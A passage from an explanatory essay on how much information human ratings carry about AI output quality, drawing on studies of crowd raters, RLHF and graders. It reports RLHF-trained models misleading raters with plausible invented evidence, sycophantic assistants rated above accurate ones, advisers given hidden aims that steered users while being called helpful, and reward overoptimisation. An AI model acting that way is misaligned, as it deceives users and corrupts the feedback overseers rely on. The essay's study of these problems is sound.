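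|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Normal | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd found fewer factual mistakes as the wording became more assertive, while the researchers found more. Even if every mistake the crowd reported was real, they caught only about one in eleven in the assertive outputs, compared with a little over half in the cautious ones. Chance could explain much of the researchers' increase from 12.5 to 24.6 percent, which amounts to only about eight outputs, but it can't easily explain the gap between the crowd's 2.2 percent and the researchers' 24.6 percent on the assertive outputs.

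The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so the styles differed in more than tone. The crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

A third group rated how assertive each output was, and more assertive outputs also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may have raised the scores, or good answers may simply sound more confident.

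### Raters before and after RLHF

Overall error rates don't show whether the crowd and the researchers flagged the same outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared each human verdict with a known answer, for outputs from the same model before and after RLHF.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

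For the passages, the researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, earning $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each decision and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped people from both groups who did badly or carelessly in a training round.

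The programmers' pay depended on their stated confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100 percent confidence and $4 at 75 percent, a wrong verdict earned $1 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Claiming certainty always gave the highest expected pay, since even a random guess made with full confidence would average $5. The researchers warn against reading these confidence levels as probabilities. They counted anything above 50 percent as approval.

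They trained one version of the passage model with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on this task, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests. Raters then judged each model's outputs for the same 250 questions before and after training. The raters didn't know which version had written an output, and none of them saw a question twice.

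| | Approval rate | Raters' error rate (percent) | False positive rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs | up 14.3 points | 31.3 → 45.7 | up 18.3 points |

Raters approved more outputs after training, but the models were correct barely more often. The false positive rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each case, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions.

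Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. They weren't trying less hard. On passages they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests.

The raters' comments help explain the errors. The untrained passage model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. The trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued consistently for its choice. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied on their own tests instead of following the logic. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the official ones.

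### How much information the labels carried

We can estimate the information in these labels from the error rates if we also know how often the models were right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran part of the experiment and put the original passage model's accuracy at about 52 percent before training with the general reward and 50 percent after. If b is this base rate, e the raters' error rate and f their false positive rate, the hit rate h follows from

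$$e=b(1-h)+(1-b)f$$

Before training, this gives a hit rate of 65 percent. The mutual information is then

$$I=H\big(bh+(1-b)f\big)-b\,H(h)-(1-b)\,H(f)$$

which comes to 0.024 bits per label. After training, it is 0.001 bits. In a sample of 250, labels with no information at all would produce an estimate of about 0.003 bits on average, so the raters' verdicts on the trained model may have been worthless as evidence of correctness.

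These figures assume that the false positive rates apply to every wrong output. That can't be quite right, because approval would then have risen by 16 points instead of 9.4. The estimates in bits barely depend on this assumption, because when half of all outputs are correct, the gap between the hit rate and the false positive rate is 1 − 2e, whatever the approval rate.

After training with the task-specific reward, raters' error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent. The information in a label also rose slightly, from 0.015 to 0.021 bits, assuming the base rates were about the same. Labels that are wrong more than half the time still carry information, because approval becomes evidence that an answer is wrong. The figures imply that 42 percent of the answers raters approved after training were correct, compared with 60 percent of those they rejected. Choosing approved answers had therefore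 become worse than choosing at random, which the measure in bits does not show.

For programs, the share that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, and the share they misjudged rose by 14.4. If about 35 percent of programs were correct both before and after training, these increases imply that raters approved correct programs about as often as before and faulty ones about 22 points more often. If raters approved 30 percent of faulty programs at first, the information a label gave about correctness would have fallen from about 0.09 bits to 0.01.

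The questions, time limits and pay stayed the same, and the raters came from the same group. Only the model changed, and the labels lost most of their value in two of the three setups. The information in a label therefore depends on the rater, the task and the source of the outputs together. A developer who measures this information for one model can't assume the result will hold for the next, even with the same raters and instructions.

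### A dispute over the training

Chandna and colleagues argue that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer to about 87 percent of the questions. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. A model trained this way can become more persuasive but has little chance of becoming more accurate.

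They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human ratings or test the task-specific reward. On the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything either.

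The criticism seriously weakens the case that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it does much less to undermine the measurements of the raters, who saw the full passage and judged outputs that the trained model had produced. The raters judged those outputs less accurately, whatever made the outputs more persuasive. In an extra experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead. Correctness improved and false approvals rose much less, which suggests that the reward also mattered.

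### Expertise, time and assistance

A QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute, but the raters had only three minutes. They probably made some of their errors because they lacked time, and by the data-processing inequality, no reward model could recover from their labels information they didn't have time to notice. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it can't establish how much a longer one would have helped.

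Mathematical proofs give some idea of what experts can do under better conditions. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs by six AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. They had official solutions where these existed and could decline to grade a proof. Later in the project, they also saw AI-written summaries that pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. They judged 43 percent of the proofs correct.

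The proofs had no answer key, so the evidence of the judges' accuracy is indirect. Two judges graded about 10 percent of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of those. If their errors were independent, each judge was wrong about 5 percent of the time. With 43 percent of proofs correct, and assuming judges misgrade correct and incorrect proofs at the same rate, a verdict with this accuracy gives about 0.7 bits of information about whether a proof is correct. That is roughly 30 times as much as a verdict on the untrained passage model gives.

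That figure is probably too favourable. Disagreement on 9.6 percent of proofs means an average error rate of at least 4.8 percent, and the true rate could be much higher if both judges often missed the same flaws. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If judges never rejected a correct proof and missed flaws independently, the same disagreement rate would mean that each approved about 9 percent of the flawed proofs.

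Even so, these judges appear to have been much more accurate than the raters in the earlier experiments. We can't attribute this to expertise alone, because they also had reference solutions, more freedom to skip difficult items and a different task. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking proofs at this level still relies mainly on experts, which makes it expensive to do on a large scale.

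AI judges are cheaper, and GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, matched the human verdicts in the proof collection 90.8 percent of the time. But *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a harder test, in which GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two difficult Olympiad problems and approved seven, though all 48 contained critical errors. Giving it a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix the problem.

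That false positive rate of about 15 percent is a serious problem when correct proofs are rare. If only 5 of 100 proofs were correct and the judge approved all 5, it would also approve about 14 wrong ones, so only about a quarter of the approved proofs would be correct.

People and AI judges may still do better together if they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked 475 crowd workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The workers could search the web and completed about 25 checks an hour. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the verdicts of more careful human raters.

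Individual workers were right 75.1 percent of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 workers per sentence, was right 80.6 percent of the time. If the workers' errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90 percent of the time, so the extra raters gave less than half the expected improvement. An AI fact-checker with access to a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time.

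The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the workers' majority verdict. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 percent across all sentences. The workers were less accurate than the AI overall, but their verdicts added information where its confidence was low.

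Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping workers with these difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning led them to rely on it too much, including when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3 percent, which implies the workers were right about 85 percent of the time on the 280 sentences. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since workers gave the unassisted ratings in the first round of the study.

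As workers gained experience, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Testing an assistance tool on newcomers can therefore overstate how much it will help a regular rating team. The result covers only short factual claims that a person can look up, which are easier to check than a long proof or a large program.

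### Correctness and usefulness

All these experiments measure whether raters can recognise a correct output, which is easier to define than whether the output helped anyone. The APPS experiment counted a program as wrong whether it failed one test or all of them. Someone who needed a rough first draft might have found a program that failed one test useful and one that failed them all a waste of time.

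A correct output can also be of little help. In the passage experiment, an answer counted as correct if the model picked the right option, even if it had invented the evidence for its choice. That evidence could badly mislead someone who wanted to understand the passage, but if a rater distrusted it and rejected the answer, the rejection would have counted as an error.

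## Experiments that compare ratings with what people then achieved

To find out whether an AI system's output is useful as well as correct, some researchers measure how well people do with its help. They also ask people to rate the system or its output. The experiment with AI-written plans, which the basketball and Auckland Aces examples came from, did this for individual outputs. Most of the other experiments compared whole assistants.

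### The plans experiment

Balepur and colleagues used 150 math problems and 150 trivia questions that each took several steps to answer. They chose questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan, and rewrote any that were ambiguous. Four language models wrote 600 plans, two for each question, and were told not to reveal the answer or any intermediate result.

The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. Before working on a question, most of them looked at both plans and voted for the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. Each user then got one of the two plans at random, regardless of the vote. The steps appeared one at a time, and users had a calculator for math and a search engine for trivia. They could keep trying for three minutes. The researchers collected 5,584 votes, or about 19 per question, and 4,388 attempts to follow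 a plan, or about seven per plan. The 12 fastest and most accurate users each won $50, which gave people a reason to solve the questions well but no similar incentive to vote carefully.

Random assignment prevents strong solvers from choosing the better plans, but with only seven people per plan, one plan can still get better solvers by luck. Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this with item response theory, which examiners use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who attempt it. The chance that user j gets the right answer on the first try with plan i is

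$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of answering the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. For successful attempts, the model also assumes that people take longer when the difficulty is high and their skill is low. Both plans in a pair address the same question, so the one with the lower difficulty score counts as more helpful. The researchers got similar results when they used accuracy alone or speed alone.

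The plan with the most votes was also the more helpful one 52.0 percent of the time in math and 55.7 percent in trivia, counting each tied vote as half a match. The researchers report 129 questions on which most voters preferred the less helpful plan. Together with the two percentages, this implies 152 matches and 19 ties. Excluding ties, the majority preferred the more helpful plan 54 percent of the time across both subjects.

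### What the votes were worth in bits

To convert these percentages to bits, we can treat the vote as a symmetric channel. Either plan is equally likely to be the better one, and the vote identifies it with the same probability a in both cases. The information is then

$$I=1-H(a)$$

which comes to 0.001 bits per question in math and 0.009 bits in trivia. For comparison, the approvals in the invented 400-output example carried 0.07 bits.

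We can't learn much from these estimates alone because they are so uncertain. With 150 questions, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 44 to 60 percent in math and 48 to 64 percent in trivia. The upper ends correspond to 0.03 and 0.055 bits, many times the estimates. The plug-in method also overestimates information by about 0.005 bits on average for a sample of this size, which is more than the math estimate and about half the trivia one. If votes carried no information, chance would produce an estimate above 0.018 bits one time in 20. Both estimates are below that, so neither is distinguishable from zero.

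Treating a tie as a third kind of label instead of a coin toss raises the estimate for all 300 questions only from 0.0042 to 0.0045 bits.

### How much noise in the outcome hides

Sampling more questions would narrow these intervals, but it would not make the helpfulness scores more reliable. Each plan's score is based on about seven attempts, and by the attenuation bound, an unreliable outcome measure makes votes look less valid than they are.

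Suppose that 70 percent of all possible solvers would succeed with one plan and 60 percent with the other. If seven people try each plan, the better plan comes out ahead only 65 percent of the time, counting a draw as half a win. Even a voter who always knew which plan was better would match the results on only 65 percent of questions. If the errors in the votes and the results are independent, the formula that linked two raters' agreement to their accuracies still applies, with the results in place of the second rater. The table shows how accurate the votes might have been under this formula, assuming that every pair of plans has the same gap in success rates.

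| True success rates (percent) | Results identify the better plan (percent) | Implied accuracy of math votes | Implied accuracy of trivia votes | Bits, math | Bits, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in the results | 100 | 52 | 56 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 70 and 50 | 78 | 54 | 60 | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| 70 and 60 | 65 | 57 | 69 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

In the noisiest case, the corrected estimate of how much information the trivia votes carry is more than ten times the uncorrected one. But the correction also magnifies the sampling error. The 95 percent interval for the votes' accuracy then runs from about 42 to 96 percent, so the votes could be worthless or nearly perfect.

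The actual scores are probably more reliable than a count of seven successes and failures, because they also use solving times and adjust for skill, though it is hard to say by how much. Balepur and colleagues fitted their model five times and found the same plan in each pair more helpful every time. But they used the same attempts each time, so this doesn't show whether results from seven new solvers would favour the same plan. They also found a clear difference in success between the better and worse plans in each pair, but sorting plans by their results would produce some difference even if the two plans were equally good. A more direct check would be to divide each plan's solvers into two groups and count how often the same plan does better in both groups.

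Some evidence suggests that the scores are not all noise. Balepur and colleagues also had a GPT-4o agent follow the plans, and on 62.7 percent of trivia questions, the plan that helped the agent was also the one that helped people. Chance would rarely produce a figure that high, but the agent's advantage over the voters is small enough to be luck.

Because people worked from a random plan after voting, the researchers could also compare how they did with the plan they had chosen and with the one they had rejected. They found few differences in accuracy or speed. This comparison avoids the noise in individual plans' scores by averaging over far more attempts than the seven for any one plan. If two-thirds of the attempts came from people who had voted, each group would contain about 730 attempts per subject, and a benefit much larger than five percentage points would probably have shown up.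 A smaller benefit could have gone unnoticed. This result is better evidence than the 52 percent that following people's votes would have helped them little. It also counts against the idea that each person was choosing the plan that suited them.

### Why the votes missed what helped

Voters seem to have relied partly on features they could see at a glance. They tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. A handful of such features explained 12 to 14 percent of the variation in votes but at most 5 percent of the variation in helpfulness. Noise in the helpfulness scores would lower the second figure, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. In trivia, plans with fewer steps did help people more, so preferring them was not always a mistake.

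Other problems appeared only when people used the plans. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, 50 by people and 50 by the GPT-4o agent, and found that most solvers went wrong while carrying out a valid step. One solver had to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six letters instead of seven. A plan can make such slips more or less likely without containing an error that a voter could spot. Voters also missed some visible errors. On one math question, every voter chose a neatly organised plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct plan with a redundant final step.

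Reward models also had difficulty picking the more helpful plan. Balepur and colleagues tested six of them, and they picked it between 51 and 60 percent of the time, depending on the model and subject. One of the six, Skywork, matched people's votes on 67 percent of math questions but picked the more helpful plan on only 51 percent.

### Programmers and writers

The remaining experiments mostly compare groups of people who used different assistants. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers either no AI help or one of seven language models. Some of the models suggested code as people typed, and others answered questions in a chat window. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could, and a task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests.

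The feedback labels in this experiment recorded whether programmers accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat. Companies can collect these labels far more easily than completion times. The labels correlated with how helpful programmers found the assistant, but not necessarily with how well they performed. Models that scored higher on standard coding tests did help people finish tasks faster.

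This is weak evidence against acceptance rates in general, because the comparison included only three autocomplete models and four chat models. With so few models, even a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. Acceptance is also ambiguous, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion and then spends five minutes repairing it produces the same label as one who accepts perfect code.

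In a larger experiment on writing, ratings and results moved in opposite directions. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 297 people write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used an interface that made them plan before the AI wrote anything. One panel had questions about the message, the intended reader and the goal, and another broke the task into parts. The others used an ordinary chat window and document editor.

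The planners' briefs scored 0.09 points higher, or 0.29 standard deviations, on a quality scale from 1 to 4. Yet the planners rated the AI's helpfulness 0.34 points lower on a five-point scale, felt less in control and reported more mental effort. They also did slightly better on the second brief, when everyone used the ordinary interface. Only half of the participants answered a follow-up survey about three days later. Of those who did, 65 percent of the planners could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46 percent of the others.

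An AI judge produced the main quality scores, so the outcome in this experiment was itself a rating. Kewenig and colleagues checked the AI judge's scores against human ratings of 107 briefs. The human raters found a larger advantage for the planners, 0.44 points, so a quirk of the AI judge is unlikely to explain the result. Neither set of ratings shows that a client or a city council would have made better use of the briefs.

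The lower helpfulness ratings may not have been mistakes, either. The planners spent 28 minutes on the first brief and 16 on the others. Someone who spends 12 extra minutes on a slightly better brief could reasonably consider the tool less helpful. The planners also never tried the ordinary interface on the same task, so they could not know that their brief was better than it would otherwise have been.

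People have trouble judging how much a tool has helped them because they don't see what would have happened without it. Kewenig and colleagues cite a case in which experienced software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. Participants decided how to donate money after talking to an AI adviser, another person or nobody. They rated the AI advisers more convincing than the human ones, but donation decisions did not differ across the three groups. Advice could still have changed individual decisions if it led some people to give more and others less.

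### Comparing assistants and judging single cases

The worse of two assistants can get higher ratings even when ratings are informative about individual cases. Suppose 100 people use assistant X and another 100 use assistant Y, which is less effective but more pleasant.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users who succeeded | 80 | 60 |
| Successful users who approved | 48 | 54 |
| Unsuccessful users who approved | 4 | 20 |
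| Total approvals | 52 | 74 |

A developer who compares average ratings will choose Y, although X helps more people. But for both assistants, approval is a good sign that the user succeeded. Among X's users, 92 percent of those who approved succeeded, compared with 67 percent of those who didn't. Among Y's users, the figures are 73 and 23 percent. Across all 200 people, a rating gives 0.07 bits of information about whether that person succeeded. The developer could therefore use low ratings to find conversations that went wrong.

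It is also possible for single ratings to carry little information about success while their average shows which assistant succeeds more often. Suppose users of both assistants approve 75 percent of successes and 45 percent of failures. A single rating then carries less than 0.07 bits of information about whether the user succeeded. But X will get approval from 69 percent of its users and Y from 63 percent, and with 10,000 ratings of each, that difference is unmistakable. Averaging would not, however, correct the comparison if people rated one assistant more generously than the other for the same result.

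The writing experiment is therefore a reason to distrust average ratings when comparing a demanding interface with an easy one. It does not show whether, among people using the same interface, those who found the AI more helpful wrote better briefs. The plans experiment examined single cases by testing whether votes identified the better of two particular plans.

### Accurate and agreeable assistants

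An assistant's manner can also affect how generously people rate it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one language model by varying its instructions. One was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. Another was told to be mildly agreeable, a third to be strongly agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

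The four versions performed about equally well on neutral questions but differed greatly when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure (percent) |
|---|---|
| Told to be objective | 81.9 |
| No special instructions | 59.6 |
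| Mildly agreeable | 44.7 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7 |

People rated the objective version lower than each of the others, by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale for respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 points for satisfaction. They also trusted it less than the version without special instructions. The strongly agreeable version gave up far more correct answers under pressure than the version without special instructions, but the two versions' ratings did not differ significantly.

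These users were discussing matters of opinion and never saw the separate test that produced the accuracy scores, so they were not choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it expressed disagreement. The experiment does show that ratings from ordinary conversations can miss a very large difference in reliability, because those conversations may never test it.

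In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one version of the assistant and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5. The average improvement was 0.30 points, and final quality did not differ significantly between versions after adjusting for the first drafts (p = 0.96). The versions could still have differed in usefulness. The 95 percent interval for the objective version runs from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better than the version without special instructions, and 0.18 points is more than half of the average improvement. The emails were also simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, which many people can write well without help. On this evidence, people approved less of the more accurate assistant, and it had no detectable benefit for their writing.

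Other experiments conflict on how much people like agreeable AI. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study with more than 2,400 participants, some of whom read about personal conflicts and saw either a flattering response or a polite but critical one. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers, led by a group at Stanford, found that people trusted and preferred chatbots that justified their convictions. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people used AI advice on 30 kinds of decision and did not prefer more sycophantic advice. The advice also tended to move people away from their initial leanings, even though it favoured considerations that supported those leanings. People may want agreement more when asking whether they behaved badly than when making a decision, but the two studies differ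 in too many ways to confirm this.

### Misleading advisers that people called helpful

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers that misled people on purpose, whereas agreeable assistants may do so as a side effect. Each of 233 people considered three hypothetical decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a fight with a friend. Every decision had one option that the researchers considered best and three worse ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser.

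One group had a neutral adviser, a second had an adviser with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third had one that also used established psychological tactics. The instructions expressed the hidden aim as a score, giving the adviser 100 points if the user ended up with the option it was promoting, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the best one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the version that the journal PNAS published in September 2026.

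In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a worse option in about 42 percent of cases with either misleading adviser, compared with 13 percent with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in about 60 percent of cases with a misleading adviser. The figure for the neutral adviser is unclear, either 28 or 36 percent, because the preprint's abstract and results section give different numbers.

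Most people nevertheless described their adviser as helpful:

| Adviser | Called helpful, financial (percent) | Called helpful, emotional (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5 | 87.1 |
| Hidden aim | 86.8 | 86.4 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9 | 75.6 |

Suppose an auditor knows that half of a company's advisers are neutral and half have a hidden aim but no special tactics. If a financial user rates an adviser "helpful", the chance that the adviser has a hidden aim falls only from 50 to 47 percent. If an emotional user gives the same rating, the chance hardly changes. A financial user's verdict gives about 0.03 bits of information on which kind of adviser the user had, and an emotional user's gives almost none.

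These estimates are rough because each group had only about 40 people. The financial figures correspond to 39 of 40 people with the neutral adviser and 33 of 38 with the adviser that had a hidden aim, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants' comments were more informative than their verdicts. Among financial users, 29 percent of those whose adviser used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, and none of those with the neutral adviser did. Whether a user made such a comment gave about 0.16 bits of information on which of these two advisers they had, compared with 0.07 bits for the verdict.

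An adviser can even earn better ratings by spreading falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. On average, people rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it.

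People in these experiments rated an adviser before they could know whether its advice was good. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people find out, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never.

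In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation and later rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to follow the adviser in real life. The adviser that had always been right scored 4.1, and the one that had always been wrong scored 2.5. In another experiment, students never learned the answers, and the scores were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. These students estimated that the adviser with the bad record was wrong more often, but they underestimated how often.

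Jones and colleagues ran a third experiment with 420 students, randomly assigning them to learn the answers or not. On the last question, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the student had been confident about. Among students who had discussed the questions with the adviser but never learned the answers, 48 percent gave in to an adviser that had always been wrong and 38 percent to one that had always been right. Among those who had learned the answers, the figures were 21 and 67 percent. Learning the answers made students much better at recognising a bad adviser, but also easier to mislead when a previously good adviser was wrong.

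This suggests that companies could get more informative ratings by waiting until users know whether the code ran or the advice worked. Waiting would not help when users never find out, or when an outcome has so many causes that they can't judge what the advice contributed.

### When the preference is what matters

Some people will object that an assistant should give users what they want, whether or not it improves their test scores. Balepur and colleagues partly agree. They write that "user preferences still matter", and warn that an AI trained only to produce measurable success could become paternalistic. Whoever defines success also decides what other people should care about, but a person might choose a slower plan because it is more enjoyable, or a less polished brief because it takes less time.

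For some outcomes, a rating is the best evidence available. If people feel that an assistant treated them without respect, no later test of their writing can show that they felt otherwise. An accurate but unpleasant assistant may also do little good if people stop using it. On this view, the low ratings in Naveed and Fain's discussions point to a real fault, and developers should try to correct it without making the assistant less accurate.

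This defence works less well for the votes on plans. Users had to say which plan would help them answer more accurately and quickly, so a vote was a prediction that could be wrong. Voting for the plan that led to the wrong answer didn't mean that a user wanted a wrong answer. To learn what people value for its own sake, researchers would have to ask something else, such as which plan users would prefer if both worked equally well.

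A person's preferences can also conflict. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. If a user wants the truth but gives higher ratings to an assistant that agrees with them, a developer who follows only the ratings will ignore the user's wish for the truth. Measuring whether the answers were true is a way to respect that wish.

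The misleading advisers are harder to evaluate because they changed the preferences that people might use to judge them. After the conversations, participants gave higher ratings to the options the advisers had secretly promoted. If the only standard is whether people end up with what they now prefer, an adviser can score well by changing what they prefer. People's earlier preferences are not a perfect standard either, since good advice should sometimes change them. Asking people what they want after they learn the relevant facts, including the adviser's goal, would be more informative.

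## What happens when models are trained on the labels

Most measurements of feedback labels use outputs that weren't optimized to score well on them. Using the labels as a training reward makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that don't deserve their scores. Labels can therefore predict outcomes well on ordinary outputs but badly on outputs from a model trained on those labels. This may partly explain why raters approved more wrong answers after RLHF in the experiments described earlier.

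### What optimisation does to errors

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers. Two appear 49 percent of the time each and have true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has a quality of 0.4. The reward gives 60 percent weight to quality and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature. If only the rare answer has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On the untrained model's outputs, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82, so a developer would have good reason to trust the reward.

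The RLHF objective given earlier has an exact solution, in which the trained model gives answer y with probability

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Lowering β, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, increases the pressure to score highly:

| β | Best answer (percent) | Middling answer (percent) | Rare bad answer (percent) | Average reward | Average quality |
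|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 49 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78 | 13 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75 | 2 | 23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14 | 0 | 86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

During training, the reward being optimized keeps rising, but quality rises and then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which further increases in that reward come with a lower true reward. It cites a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found the same rise and fall in language models. Their "true" reward came from a second reward model that stood in for people, so they measured a drop in agreement with a simulated rater and did not measure real outcomes.

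Random errors are much less dangerous because they average out as labels accumulate. If every vote between two answers has a 30 percent chance of being recorded the wrong way round, each vote carries only 0.12 bits about which answer is better. A reward model can still learn the right ranking, but it needs about six times as many votes. This is possible because when a true share p of votes favors one answer, the expected recorded share is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is above half exactly when p is. With limited data, some random errors remain in the reward model, and training can exploit those too.

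A weak label with random errors can be a better reward than a stronger label that consistently overrates some rare kind of output, so the number of bits in a label doesn't determine whether training on it will work.

### Labels that disagree can train similar behaviour

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In one version, 50 people compared each pair of video clips and the majority vote became the label. In the other, a program labelled the clips using a hand-written formula for success at the task. The researchers then used the same formula to compare each figure's performance with that of a figure trained directly on the formula.

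Both sources labelled the same clips in the first of ten rounds. After a short period of training on those labels, the results were:

| Task | Human and program labels matched (percent) | Performance with human labels | Performance with program labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Run | 58 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The human and program labels matched least often on running, where performance was most similar. Some of the mismatches were probably harmless, because people often declared a tie between two clips of aimless movement, while the program never did. Human labels even gave better early results, although the program's labels were perfect by the researchers' measure of success. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties helped.

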